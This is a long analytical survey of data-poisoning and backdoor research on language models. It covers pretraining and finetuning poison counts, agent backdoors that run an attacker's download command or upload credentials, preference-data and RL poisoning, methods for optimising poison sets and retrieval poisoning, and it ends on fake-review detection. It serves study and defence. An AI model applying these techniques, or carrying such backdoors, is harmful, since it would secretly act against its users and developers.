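The largest model needed no more than 250 poisoned documents to learn the backdoor. If learning it had required a fixed poisoning rate, and the smallest model had needed its full 0.0035%, the largest would have needed about 5,400. The backdoor also appeared at about the same point in training at every model size, after the model had read a similar number of poisoned documents.

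In a second experiment, with a less destructive target, Souly and colleagues continued pretraining a half-trained 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model on data that included documents that switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poison rate from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success again tracked the number of poisoned documents the model had trained on. Packing many of them into one batch (the group of examples used for a single weight update) made the attack less efficient. Perhaps learning the backdoor takes a certain number of separate updates as well as a certain amount of text.

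### Finetuning follows the same rule

Souly and colleagues then finetuned Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo to obey harmful requests only when a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed. When they taught GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch to German instead, the success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples for all three dataset sizes.

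They fitted an equation to the Llama results, where *n* is the size of the dataset and *β* the poison count:

*attack success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)*

The success rate stays fixed as *n* grows only if *0.86^β × ln n* stays constant. Going from 1,000 to 100,000 examples multiplies *ln n* by 1.67, so the attacker must add *ln 1.67 / ln(1/0.86)* poisoned examples, which is between three and four. The required count grows roughly as log log *n*, which is why Souly and colleagues call it "near-constant". They warn that other equations would fit nearly as well, so this one is a poor guide to much larger datasets.

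The number of poisoned examples needed can also depend on the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, lowering the learning rate raised the number from 20 to 90. An attacker usually can't know this setting.

In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) tested a more harmful backdoor, which makes an agent upload the user's credentials once the system date reaches a chosen year. They finetuned a 4-billion-parameter model 161 times, varying the number of poisoned conversations from 25 to 3,181 and clean ones from 795 to 3,181. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned conversations reached a 90% success rate, even when poison made up almost half of the data. Success became common from about 1,000 poisoned conversations. Chance mattered a great deal near the threshold, where four runs with the same amounts of data had success rates from 23% to 99.7%.

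Clean data also taught the model when not to produce the backdoor behavior. Of the 36 successfully backdoored models trained on at least as many clean conversations as poisoned ones, 31 showed the behavior on no more than 2% of ordinary requests. Only 7 of the 27 trained on more poisoned conversations than clean ones stayed within that limit.

A plausible reason that more clean text doesn't weaken the backdoor is that it rarely contradicts the poisoned documents. If no genuine document contains the trigger, every document that does contain it supports the attacker's rule, no matter how much clean text is added. A common trigger also appears in genuine documents, which can contradict the rule. BITE's poisoned reviews, for example, had to compete with every genuine review that used the word "rather". Similarly, a merchant who wants the word "toaster" to set off a recommendation must outweigh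 the honest pages about toasters, whose number grows with the dataset. Souly and colleagues tested only rare triggers, so their result may not hold for common ones.

### From gibberish to a harmful command

Hu and colleagues asked whether pretraining poison could make an agent run an attacker's command, and whether the backdoor would survive the training that turns a text predictor into an agent. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on the same 100 billion tokens of web text, with a poison rate of 0.1%. Each model then went through three stages of clean post-training:

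- *Supervised finetuning* trains a model to imitate example answers.
- *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) uses pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one.
- *Group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO) is a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several answers to a task, and training favours those that score above the group's average.

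The target command downloads and runs a program from the attacker's server. One trigger was a rare string of symbols, which an attacker would have to put where the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing a certain company's name, which that company's staff would type on their own.

The attack's success depended heavily on the form of the poison. Demonstrations were conversations in which an assistant answers the trigger with the command. Declarations stated the rule as a fact, for example in apparent technical notes. For the largest model and the company-name trigger, the headline success rate was 3.2% with demonstrations and 92.7% with declarations. Hu and colleagues suggest that later training on clean conversations easily overwrites a conversational habit but leaves apparent knowledge intact.

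These are the results for declarations after all the clean training:

| Parameters | Company name: per answer | Company name: any of 32 | Rare string: per answer | Rare string: any of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.7% | 13.1% | 0.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 10.9% | 51.9% | 0.4% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 50.9% | 92.7% | 1.8% | 10.5% |

The 92.7% figure is the share of test prompts for which at least one of 32 sampled answers contained the command. This is a reasonable measure of the attacker's chance of success, since a working agent may encounter the trigger many times and the attacker needs to succeed only once. The chance that a single request produces the command was lower, averaging 50.9% over three training runs that ranged from 37.2% to 61.8%.

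The successes were concentrated on certain prompts, so repeating a prompt that has failed might achieve little. If each answer had an independent 50.9% chance of containing the command, the share of prompts that produced it at least once in 32 answers would round to 100%, but about 7% of prompts never did. For the rare string, an independent 1.8% chance per answer would give 44% over 32 answers, but the measured figure was 10.5%.

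Counting a success if any of 32 attempts succeeds also makes accidental successes more likely to be counted, so it needs a control measured in the same way. Models pretrained without poison never produced the command. When Hu and colleagues removed the rare string from the prompts, poisoned models produced the command on at most 1% of them. They searched the answers for the command and didn't run it, but a language model judged that 98.5% of a sample from the company-name tests would have worked as written.

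A poison rate of 0.1% amounts to about 500,000 documents here. With 2,500 documents and the rare string, the largest model produced the command on 1.4% of prompts by the any-of-32 measure, or in 0.07% of answers. With 250 documents, the success rate was zero in all five configurations that Hu and colleagues tried. Their documents were short, so 2,500 of them contain about 500,000 tokens. That much poison rarely produced a command, although a slightly smaller amount, 420,000 tokens, reliably produced gibberish in the experiments by Souly and colleagues.

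### Are larger models easier to poison?

Hu and colleagues found that the backdoor's success rate rose steeply with model size, while Souly and colleagues found it nearly constant. These results are compatible because Hu and colleagues gave every model the same clean text and the same poison, so only size varied, while Souly and colleagues increased the clean text along with the size. If a larger model learns more from each poisoned document, and extra clean text weakens the backdoor slightly, the two effects could roughly cancel out. Souly and colleagues offer a similar explanation.

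Older finetuning experiments also suggest that larger models are more vulnerable to poisoning when trained on the same data. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023), a 3-billion-parameter model made more than twice as many of the attacker's intended errors as a 770-million-parameter model. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024) found the same tendency on average across several model families, although larger versions of Google's Gemma 2 were probably harder to poison.

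The two groups also measured at different times. Souly and colleagues tested for gibberish immediately after pretraining, while Hu and colleagues took their headline figures after three further stages of training. They suspect that larger models are better at retaining a rarely seen association through later training. If so, two models could learn a backdoor equally well and differ only in how much of it they retain.

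The trend with size is less regular than the table suggests. Hu and colleagues also trained one model of each size on 50,000 poisoned documents with the rare string, using more clean text for larger models, a design close to that of Souly and colleagues. The any-of-32 rates were 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8% for the small, medium and large models. One run per size is too few to establish a trend in either direction.

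### What later training removes

A developer can unknowingly undo a backdoor through later training. Souly and colleagues finetuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo that had been backdoored to switch to German when the prompt contained a trigger. Training on a hundred German questions with English answers cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30%. Similar training reduced the rate for Pythia almost to zero. But these examples directly contradicted the backdoor, and a developer who doesn't know the target behaviour could supply them only by chance.

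Safety training on clean data can nearly eliminate a backdoor that makes a model obey harmful requests. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted such a backdoor during supervised finetuning. They needed to poison only 90 of the 4,500 examples that teach refusal (2%) for the backdoor to succeed more than 90% of the time. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) on unpoisoned data then reduced the success rate to nearly zero, as did *PPO-based training* on unpoisoned data. In PPO-based training, a reward model learns from people's comparisons to score answers. A reinforcement-learning method called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) then trains the language model to earn higher scores without drifting too far from its starting point.

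Yet clean DPO hardly affected the backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted, which went from 92.0% to 91.3%. Both groups took their preference pairs from the same public collection, which teaches models to avoid harmful answers. Such pairs contradict a backdoor that unlocks harmful answers, but they have little bearing on which command an agent runs during a routine setup task. Later training seems to remove a backdoor when it happens to correct the behavior the backdoor triggers, so an attacker can choose a behavior that the training doesn't correct.

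### Poison at two stages

Sanderson and colleagues also showed that a backdoor can be dormant after clean training without being gone. They poisoned supervised finetuning and then the preference data, using the same trigger in both. For the smallest model, with 1.7 billion parameters, the results were:

| Refusal examples poisoned | DPO pairs poisoned | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 4% | 0% | 0% |
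| 0% | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |

Percentages of different datasets are a poor measure of an attacker's budget. Sanderson and colleagues describe the second and third rows as equal budgets because both add up to 1.5%, but the split attack used fewer poisoned examples. It poisoned 0.5% of 4,500 refusal examples, or about 23, and 1% of the preference pairs. If they used the whole public set of 42,537 pairs, that 1% is 425, which brings the total to about 450, compared with about 640 for poisoning 1.5% of the pairs.

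With PPO-based training, poisoning only the refusal examples or only the preference pairs did not work. Poisoning 2% of the refusal examples and 5% of the preference pairs together succeeded on the larger models but not on the smallest. Testing either dataset by itself would have made the attack look harmless.

The two poisoned stages reinforced each other only when they shared a trigger. When Sanderson and colleagues gave them different triggers, as unrelated attackers would, the later poison dominated and the earlier one had little or no effect. A clean DPO stage between supervised finetuning and PPO also suppressed the first backdoor, and poisoned PPO data could not restore it. The main danger is therefore a single attacker with access to both datasets, which is difficult to get.

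### Preference data

A backdoor may need little poisoned preference data. Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?*, report that poisoning 0.5% of the data is enough for DPO, compared with at least 4% for PPO-based training. In their dataset, those rates are about 212 and 1,700 pairs. The attacker adds a trigger to the prompt and swaps the labels so that the harmful answer becomes the preferred one.

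The comparison overstates PPO's advantage over DPO, because the 0.5% figure applies only when the attacker first trains a model on clean data and uses it to select the most influential pairs. With randomly chosen pairs, DPO also needed 4% to 5%. After five passes through the data, GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of one DPO model's answers at 3.42 out of 5 with 0.5% selected poison and 3.43 with 4% random poison, but only 2.26 with 0.5% random poison. The PPO figure comes from *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (2023), which describes its attack as effective from 5%. Selecting pairs by the gap in reward between their two answers did not help in that paper, so DPO appears to have an additional weakness, though an attacker has to do extra work to exploit it.

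These preference experiments used a dataset of fixed size, so we can't tell from them whether the attack depends on the number of poisoned pairs (212) or their share of the dataset (0.5%). If the finding by Souly and colleagues carries over to preference data, a company with ten times as many pairs would be no safer.

### When clean reinforcement learning strengthens a backdoor

GRPO can score answers by a fixed rule, such as whether a sum is correct, instead of by human preferences. Sanderson and colleagues point out that this leaves an attacker no preference labels to corrupt, but the attacker can still exploit the reward. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (Lai, Carlini and colleagues, 2026) used poisoned finetuning data to teach models to forward questions to a server that the attacker controls. After finetuning, the models did so in at most 0.2% of answers,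 which a developer could easily miss. The developer then ran GRPO on clean data with a reward that the attacker had not tampered with.

The attacker's server returned correct answers, so the rare responses that used it scored well. Suppose a model writes four answers to a hard question. Three are wrong and score 0, and the fourth uses the server and scores 1. The fourth answer beats the group's average of 0.25, so training makes that answer and its server call more likely. In one setup, the model wrote 64 answers per training step, so at a rate of 0.2% a call would occur about once every eight steps, and each rewarded call would make later calls more likely.

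Lai and colleagues found that, by the end of reinforcement learning, both Qwen3-8B and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 called the server in 40% to 98% of answers to training questions and 13% to 30% of answers to new ones. Versions with a trigger needed only 30 poisoned examples for Qwen and 9 for Claude. Without a trigger, the Qwen backdoor needed about 3,000 examples to reach a level that the triggered version reached with 40 to 45. They suggest that the untriggered version has to overcome the model's habit of answering directly, and has to do so on every question. This fits the idea that a backdoor needs the least poison where clean data doesn't contradict it.

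The server could also pass on other habits. When it gave correct answers along with a request to recommend a certain brand of 3D printer, the share of Qwen's answers that mentioned the brand rose from 7% to 68% on a separate set of questions about which 3D printer to buy. By then, Qwen did not need to call the server. This part of the attack failed on Claude, which refused to copy the advertisement.

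Reinforcement learning amplified the backdoor only because using the server increased the reward. It should suppress a planted behaviour that lowers the reward. It also did not amplify one of the weaker backdoors, perhaps because the model used the server too rarely for training to reinforce it. The attack also requires a training environment with internet access, a server that stays online throughout training, and training questions similar enough to the poisoned ones. A developer could block it by cutting off the network or by looking for unexplained connections.

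### Simple targets and small models

Matsuoka objects that the 250-document result is for a backdoor that makes models output gibberish, not one that steals data, and that the largest model tested was far smaller than frontier models. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that more complex behaviour may need more data.

The 2026 results support the objection to the number 250. Hu and colleagues got nothing from 250 documents, and the credential-stealing agent needed at least 750 examples, although finetuning is a more direct route than pretraining. There is also a theoretical reason to expect higher counts for complicated triggers. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that planting a trigger through the labels of poisoned examples amounts to teaching the model to recognise it. Standard learning theory then puts the number of examples needed in the worst case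 at about

*(d + log(1/δ)) / ε*

where *d* measures how rich the set of possible trigger rules is, *ε* is the error rate the attacker will accept and *δ* is the chance of failing to reach it. Doubling *d* roughly doubles the count. A rule as hard to learn as a cipher can't be planted this way at all, and when Kaneko tried one on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the backdoor did no better than chance. The proof concerns the complexity of the trigger, however, and leaves open how the count grows with the complexity of the behaviour.

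A backdoor can cause complex harm even when the model only learns a simple behaviour. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, the command is a fixed string that a model can memorise, but the program it downloads can do anything the agent has permission to do, and the attacker can rewrite that program after the model is in use. The objection is stronger against backdoors that have to adapt to their surroundings, such as one that hides a different flaw in each program it edits. Lai and colleagues came closest to this kind of backdoor, raising the share of Qwen's code that was insecure from 6% to 72%, but they counted only one kind of flaw.

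The evidence on model size is better for finetuning, which has been tested on two commercial models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude Haiku 4.5. Pretraining experiments stop at 13 billion parameters for gibberish backdoors and 4 billion for command backdoors. Larger models have mostly been easier to poison, but Gemma 2 was an exception, so it is risky to extrapolate the trend to models a hundred times larger.

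How hard it is for an outsider to plant a harmful command depends on whether the number of poisoned documents or their share of the training data matters for that kind of backdoor too. If a company pretrains on 10 trillion tokens and the number matters, the 500,000 short documents that worked for Hu and colleagues might be enough, and a generator could write them cheaply. If the share matters, the attacker would need 50 million documents and would have to get all of them into the training set. Hu and colleagues' single runs at lower poisoning rates are too noisy to show which matters.

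## Optimising poisoned text: reinforcement learning compared with selection

An attacker who can insert nine examples into a finetuning set still has to choose which nine. Researchers who study poison counts usually draw the examples at random, which is reasonable only if one draw works about as well as another. *Pick Your Poison* (Muhamed, Diab and colleagues, 2026) tested that assumption by varying only the choice of examples while holding the victim model, clean data, trigger, target behaviour and poison count fixed, and found that attack success rates ranged from 3% to 80%.

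Most of the tests used Llama 3 8B. In the refusal test, the attacker wants the model to refuse harmless requests that contain a certain date phrase. In the command test, the same phrase should make the model output a destructive command, and in the compliance test, a passphrase should make it agree to harmful requests. The attacker chooses a few instructions to poison from a pool of 800 or 900, adds the trigger to each, and replaces its answer.

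The only sure way to measure how well a set of poisoned examples works is to finetune the victim model on it and test the result. In the small version of the refusal test, one trial takes about three minutes on a high-end graphics processor (GPU). There are 27 billion ways to choose four instructions from 900, so trying them all on one GPU would take about 155,000 years.

### Why the best examples don't make the best set

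One shortcut is to score each example separately and take the top few. *Influence methods* such as TRAK do this with little compute, usually by calculating how far training on an example would push the victim's weights towards producing the target text. The predicted strength of a set is then the sum of its examples' scores.

Adding up the examples' individual effects gives the wrong total when examples overlap or reinforce each other. Suppose examples A, B and C would raise the success rate by 10, 9 and 6 percentage points on their own. If A and B are nearly the same, together they might add only 11 points instead of 19, while A and C might add 25. Choosing A and B because they have the largest individual effects would then give less than half the gain of choosing A and C.

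Muhamed and colleagues built one refusal set greedily, testing every remaining candidate at each step and adding the one that helped most. The success rate was 0% with two examples, 33% with three and 76% with four. These jumps may partly reflect the success measure, which counts only whether the victim's most likely output contains the target text. The first two examples may have made a refusal much more likely without making it the top choice.

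Comparisons between sets of equal size are better evidence that the combination matters. The four examples that worked best individually reached 49% together, compared with 76% for the greedy set. Four copies of the single best example reached 0%. The greedy set covered astronomy, literature, linguistics and current events, and other strong sets were similarly varied.

### A scorer for whole sets

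SAILS, the method that Muhamed and colleagues propose, predicts a set's strength from the text of all its examples together. The attacker first measures 500 random sets and trains DistilBERT, a small language model, to predict the results. Each round then has four steps:

- *Propose*: The attacker puts together 500,000 candidate sets.
- *Score*: The small model predicts the strength of each one, which takes about five minutes in total.
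- *Audit*: The attacker trains the victim on ten of them, eight with top scores and two chosen at random.
- *Refine*: The attacker adds the ten new measurements to the scorer's training data and retrains it.

At the end, the attacker keeps the set with the best measured result. The refining step matters because measuring random sets provides little information about the best ones. The best ten of 500,000 sets are the top 0.002%, and 500 random measurements have only about a 1% chance of including any set that good.

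The scorer predicts how low a probability the trained victim assigns to the target text after the trigger. It doesn't predict success rates directly because 82% of random refusal sets have a success rate of 0%, while the probability of the target text still varies among those sets.

Muhamed and colleagues prove a limit on what the attacker can lose by auditing only a shortlist. The gap between the best proposed set and the best audited one is at most the amount by which the scorer underrates the best proposed set plus the smallest amount by which it overrates any shortlisted set. Suppose the best proposed set would succeed 80% of the time but the scorer predicts 70%, so the set misses the shortlist. If the scorer overrates one shortlisted set by only 3 points, the loss is at most 13 points, even if it badly overrates the other nine sets on the ten-set shortlist. The limit doesn't cover good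 sets that the attacker never proposed, and it assumes that the shortlist contains only top-scoring sets, though a similar limit holds when random ones are included.

### What selection achieved

In the small tests, the victim trained on 100 or 200 clean examples and between two and five poisoned ones.

| Method | Trials | Refusal | Command | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random set, average | 1,500 | 4% | 39% | 28% |
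| Best random set | 1,500 | 39% | 76% | 52% |
| Best set by a variant of TRAK | 1,500 | 58% | 68% | 41% |
| SAILS | 1,500 | 72% | 92% | 67% |
| SAILS | 3,000 | 78% | 91% | 74% |
| Greedy search | 1,600 to 4,500 | 76% | 97% | 61% |

The paper's abstract reports an average gain of 30 percentage points over the strongest influence methods, but those methods had only ten trials each. When they also had 1,500 trials, the gain was 21 points. With that many trials, the TRAK variant averaged 56%, the same as picking the best of 1,500 random sets.

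The false-trigger rate stayed below 5% throughout. The compliance figures count answers that contain a stock sentence of agreement, so they don't show that the model went on to give harmful help.

Muhamed and colleagues used the smallest poison count at which the attack had some success, because selection matters most when an attacker can insert only a few examples. With many more, even a random set would probably work.

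The scorer also transferred to larger training runs, which used up to 1,000 clean examples and five or nine poisoned ones, and took about 40 minutes per trial. Training a scorer only on the small runs and then running about ten full-scale audits produced sets that succeeded 80% of the time for refusal, 69% for command and 58% for compliance. Random search with the same computing time reached 58%, 49% and 48%.

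Selection helped much less on other models. Muhamed and colleagues tested ten sets selected for Llama 3 8B and ten random sets on nine other models. The best selected set beat the best random one in 16 of 27 comparisons, compared with the 13 or 14 expected by chance. The clearest gain on the refusal test was for Llama 3.1 8B, a close relative of Llama 3 8B. An attacker who has to guess which model a company will finetune can't count on much benefit from selection.

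An attacker who knows the model but can't see its weights or gradients is better placed. Muhamed and colleagues trained Kimi-K2.5, a trillion-parameter model, through a finetuning service that reveals neither. With two poisoned examples among 200 clean ones, SAILS reached 72% after 200 trials. Random sets averaged 16%, and the best of 200 reached 46%. Another attack aimed to make a simulated shopping agent buy one expensive pair of trainers whatever the customer asked for. The best selected pair of examples succeeded in 91% of tests, against 84% for the best of 750 random pairs.

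### Rewarding a generator for the trained victim's behaviour

Selection can only use existing text. Reinforcement learning could train a generator to write better examples, using the policy gradient as ARG did. However, the reward takes much more compute to calculate, because a poisoned training set can't be scored until a victim model has trained on it, whereas ARG's recommender could score a fake review immediately.

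Muhamed and colleagues tried this on SmolLM-360M, a small model that takes about a minute to train and test. The generator, Llama 3.1 8B, wrote two instructions at a time. The researchers added the trigger and a refusal to each, then trained SmolLM on the pair and 20 clean examples. The generator's reward increased with the trained model's probability of producing the refusal after the trigger.

One variant of GRPO used to optimise poisoned text gives credit only to the best output in each group of eight, in proportion to its lead over the second best. This suits an attacker, who needs one strong set of poisoned text and gains nothing from a high average across outputs.

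The generator's best success rate was 74%, after about 6,500 evaluations. SAILS, which selects from 50,000 existing instructions, reached 68% after about 370. At one minute per evaluation, reinforcement learning took about four and a half days of GPU time and selection took about six hours. The paper's appendix gives 1,068 evaluations for the same 68%, which would reduce the difference from about eighteenfold to sixfold. By either count, reinforcement learning used many more evaluations to gain six percentage points. The 74% also came from the best of four training configurations, so finding it probably took more than 6,500 evaluations.

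The same number of evaluations would cost more with a larger victim:

| Victim | One trial | 370 trials | 6,500 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM-360M, finetuned | 1 minute | 6 GPU-hours | 108 GPU-hours |
| Llama 3 8B, small test | 3 minutes | 19 GPU-hours | 325 GPU-hours |
| Llama 3 8B, full test | 40 minutes | 247 GPU-hours | 4,333 GPU-hours |

Muhamed and colleagues put the price of 76 GPU-hours at $75 to $150. At that rate, the most expensive search in the table would cost less than $9,000, which a company or a well-funded criminal group could afford. But if each trial meant pretraining a 1.4-billion-parameter model for 128 GPU-hours, a short run by current standards, 6,500 trials would take 832,000 GPU-hours. An attacker would therefore have to train the generator on much smaller models and hope that its poison still worked on the target model.

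Part of the expense comes from giving one reward to a whole dataset, which doesn't show which examples contributed to it. *Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target* (2026) describes training a generator of training data with a reward for each example, equal to the example's exact influence on the final measurement, traced through the target model's training. The paper notes that the direct approach of rewarding whole datasets could be thousands of times more expensive than an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem, and shows that the per-example rewards closely approximate the same policy gradient. But tracing influence through training presumably requires access to the model's gradients, which a finetuning service like the one for Kimi doesn't provide.

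### When a better score means a weaker attack

Replacing the trained victim with a scorer takes less compute, but the generator then learns to raise its score, which may not strengthen the attack. With SmolLM and a fixed scorer, the success rate levelled off at 28%. When Muhamed and colleagues retrained the scorer every five steps on new measurements, the rate reached 56%, still well below the 74% reached when real measurements were the reward.

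This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people optimise it. A larger search can produce a worse attack because it is more likely to include sets that the scorer overrates. If the scorer badly overrates one set in every 10,000, a search through 1,000 sets will probably include none of these mistakes, but a search through 500,000 will include about 50, more than enough to fill a shortlist of ten.

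In Muhamed and colleagues' experiments with TRAK on SmolLM, enlarging the pool from 900 instructions to 50,000 raised the best TRAK scores but lowered the attack's success rate from 36% to 16%. With the same larger pool, SAILS's success rate rose from 60% to 68% because SAILS corrects its scorer and measures the final candidates.

In another experiment, rewriting one poisoned example word by word to raise its TRAK score roughly doubled the score in all three Llama tests. Success rose from 38% to 69% on the refusal test but stayed between 9% and 13% on the other two, and the text often became gibberish. For an attacker who can't afford to train the victim model, a rising score is therefore poor evidence that the attack is improving.

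### Matching gradients without trial runs

An attacker can also compute poison without repeatedly training a victim model. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues (2026) tried to make a model associate a secret prompt with a secret response when neither appears in its training data. The method is meant for dataset owners who want to prove that someone trained on their data without permission.

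The method starts with a model that the attacker has already trained. The attacker calculates the *secret gradient*, the change in the weights that training on the secret pair would cause. The attacker then looks for other texts whose combined gradient points in the same direction, by maximising

*cos(g, g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ)*

where *g* is the secret gradient and *g₁* to *gₙ* are the gradients of the *n* poisoned texts. A value of 1 means that the directions match exactly. Ideally, a model that trains on these texts moves as if it had seen the secret. The search blends possible words, as Du and colleagues did, and so needs no reinforcement learning.

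The formula treats the poisoned texts as a set. In an earlier version of the paper, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) matched each text to the secret gradient separately, so several texts could redundantly match the same part of the gradient and leave the rest unmatched.

The 2025 experiments pretrained models with 135 million, 360 million and 1.4 billion parameters from scratch, with poison making up less than 0.005% of the tokens. For the largest model, the probability of seeing such a strong response by chance was about 10⁻⁵⁵. This shows that the secret left a trace in the model, but it doesn't mean the attack was near-perfect. The test counts a hit whenever a secret token is among the model's 20 most likely predictions, out of a vocabulary of 49,136. A random token would be there about once in 2,457 tries, so even a few hits are overwhelming statistical evidence. For a backdoor to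 control the model's output, the token must be the top choice or close to it.

The poison also carried over between model sizes, and worked better on the smallest model when a larger one had produced it. But Bouaziz and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows the victim's tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. The poisoned texts were also mostly incoherent. A standard quality classifier marked all of them as low quality, so a developer that filters its data would probably have removed them.

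### Writing for a search index

Reinforcement learning takes much less compute when the attack doesn't involve training the victim. Many question-answering systems search an index of documents and put the best matches into a language model's prompt, a design called *retrieval-augmented generation*. *RIPRAG* (Lv, Jin and colleagues, 2025) trained a small generator to write documents that make such a system give a wrong answer chosen by the attacker. Researchers call this poisoning too, but it doesn't change the training data or the model's weights, so deleting the documents stops the attack.

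The generator writes a document, the attacker adds it to the index and asks the question, and the answer is either the intended one or not. Success is rare at first, so the reward also includes a similarity score based on word overlap with the question and the presence of the wrong answer:

*R = λ × success + (1 − λ) × similarity*

where *λ* sets the balance between the two. When the attacker plants several documents for one question, they all share the same success reward. GRPO would subtract the group's average, and with it the whole of that shared reward. Lv and colleagues therefore compared rewards across a batch of different questions.

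Removing one part of the method at a time shows how much each contributed. These are the success rates for Qwen3-8B with three planted documents per question, on three standard question sets:

| Version | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 72% | 82% | 78% |
| Ordinary GRPO | 17% | 61% | 14% |
| No similarity reward | 9% | 24% | 6% |
| No success reward | 48% | 76% | 20% |

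The method in the last row needs no feedback from the victim system. On HotpotQA, it came within six points of the full method, so querying the system helped the generator little. On MS MARCO, feedback added 58 points.

In a more complex system that combined several search components, a single planted document succeeded between 49% and 100% of the time, depending on the language model and question set. An older method without feedback succeeded 15% to 59% of the time. One generated document gives two authors' birth years as 1859 and 1933 but concludes that the one born in 1933 was born first. It also contains wording that resembles an instruction to the model, so some of the success may come from prompt injection rather than persuasive evidence.

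RobustRAG, the strongest defence that Lv and colleagues tested, reduced attack success to between 14% and 36%, even with three planted documents. In *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026) found that re-sorting the search results with a model trained only on harmless documents cut one older attack's success rate from 72.6% to 34.8%. Older attacks often copy the question into the document. In *CamoDocs*, Jung, Zheng and colleagues (2026) kept the success rate of older attacks below 12% by discarding documents that nearly repeat the question. RIPRAG's generator also learned to copy the question, so this check would probably catch many of its documents too.

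Lv and colleagues estimate that training usually takes hundreds to thousands of rounds of adding documents and asking questions. Each round takes little compute but runs on the victim's system, where an administrator could notice it. Someone who optimises poisoned training data on their own copy of a model needs far more compute per trial but can fail thousands of times without the victim noticing.

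### What random audits miss

A company that tests its finetuning with a few random poison sets could underestimate how vulnerable it is. In the small refusal test, 82% of random sets scored 0%, so five random sets would all score 0% about 37% of the time (0.82⁵), even though a set of the same size exists that succeeds 78% of the time. The shopping agent would look similarly safe, since the median random pair had a success rate of 0% and nine out of ten pairs scored 27% or less.

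The average still matters because it is roughly what an outsider who can't run any trials should expect. An audit should report both the average and the best result of a search, along with the number of trials in that search. Defences should likewise be tested on both random and optimised poison, because the random poison that a filter blocks might have failed anyway. Muhamed and colleagues optimised their sets only for success and did not test them against detection methods, so it is unclear how many a filter would catch.

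The clean datasets were also small. Doubling the clean data in the small tests, while leaving the poison unchanged, cut the success rate to 0% for both SAILS and the influence methods. This defence depended on *full-batch training*, in which the whole dataset forms a single batch. Companies normally use *mini-batch training*, which splits the data into many small batches. With mini-batches of 32 and the same doubled data, SAILS sets reached success rates of up to 71% in individual runs, though results varied widely.

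Muhamed and colleagues attribute the difference to the noise in mini-batch training, but the number of updates may also matter. In the refusal test with doubled data, the victim sees 404 examples, four of them poisoned. Fifty full-batch passes make 50 updates, and about 1% of the examples in each are poisoned. Fifty mini-batch passes make about 650 updates, and a single poisoned example is 3% of any full-sized mini-batch that contains it. Adding clean data to mini-batch training also adds updates, which may help explain why Souly and colleagues found that the required poison count hardly grew with the size of the dataset. A developer who tests dilution as a defence should therefore use the same batch size as in real training and repeat the test several times.

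## Detecting machine-written and fake reviews

Poisoned training sets are still mostly a laboratory problem, but review sites deal with fake reviews every day. Removing a fake review protects shoppers, recommenders and AI shopping assistants, as well as any training set later scraped from the site. Many detection tools estimate whether a machine wrote the text, which does not show whether the review is fake.

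### Machine-written is not the same as fake

Even a perfect detector of machine-written text would make mistakes if it were used to find fake reviews. If a customer asks a chatbot to tidy up a complaint about a toaster's sticking lever, and the chatbot chooses most of the words, the detector would flag the review. But the review describes a real experience, so it isn't fake under the CMA's definition. The detector would also miss a fake review typed by hand by someone who was paid $10 to praise a toaster they had never used.

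Fakes of the second kind have a well-established market. *Five Stars Only* (Osborne, 2026) describes sellers who offer free products or commissions for five-star reviews on Amazon and Google Maps, often recruiting through Facebook. Specialised websites coordinate similar work by people or bots. *Automated Crowdturfing Attacks and Defenses in Online Review Systems* (Yao, Viswanath and colleagues, 2017) reports that the average asking price for a Yelp review in 2017 was $19.60, based on 20 posts sampled from a marketing forum.

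Imagine a shop with 1,000 reviews:

| | Written by a person | Written or polished by a machine |
|---|---|---|
| Based on a real experience | 810 | 90 |
| Fake | 40 | 60 |

Suppose a site has 100 fake reviews, 60 of them machine-written, and 90 honest reviews that customers wrote with chatbots. A perfect detector of machine-written text would flag these 150 reviews and miss the 40 fakes that people wrote. As more customers use chatbots, it would flag more honest reviews.

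The line between genuine and fake reviews isn't always clear. When a customer uses a chatbot to polish a complaint about a real experience, the chatbot may add a false detail, such as a burning smell the customer never mentioned. A detector that analyzes only the text can't identify which parts the customer supplied.

### Four kinds of evidence

A *supervised text classifier* learns from reviews labeled as human- or machine-written, or as genuine or fake. Authorship labels are easy to produce because a researcher can generate the machine-written reviews, but labels for fake reviews are much harder to get. Yao and colleagues, like many others, labeled reviews as fake if Yelp's filter had hidden them. A classifier trained on those labels learns to imitate the filter, including its mistakes.

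A *likelihood-based test* checks whether a text has unusually low perplexity under a language model, a sign that a similar model wrote it. The tool GLTR, for example, counts how many of a text's words were among a model's 10, 100 or 1,000 most likely predictions.

A *watermark* is a statistical pattern that a generator's developer deliberately adds to its text. In one common design, a secret key splits the possible words in half at every step, and the generator favours one half. Anyone with the key can check whether the favoured words appear more often than chance would explain.

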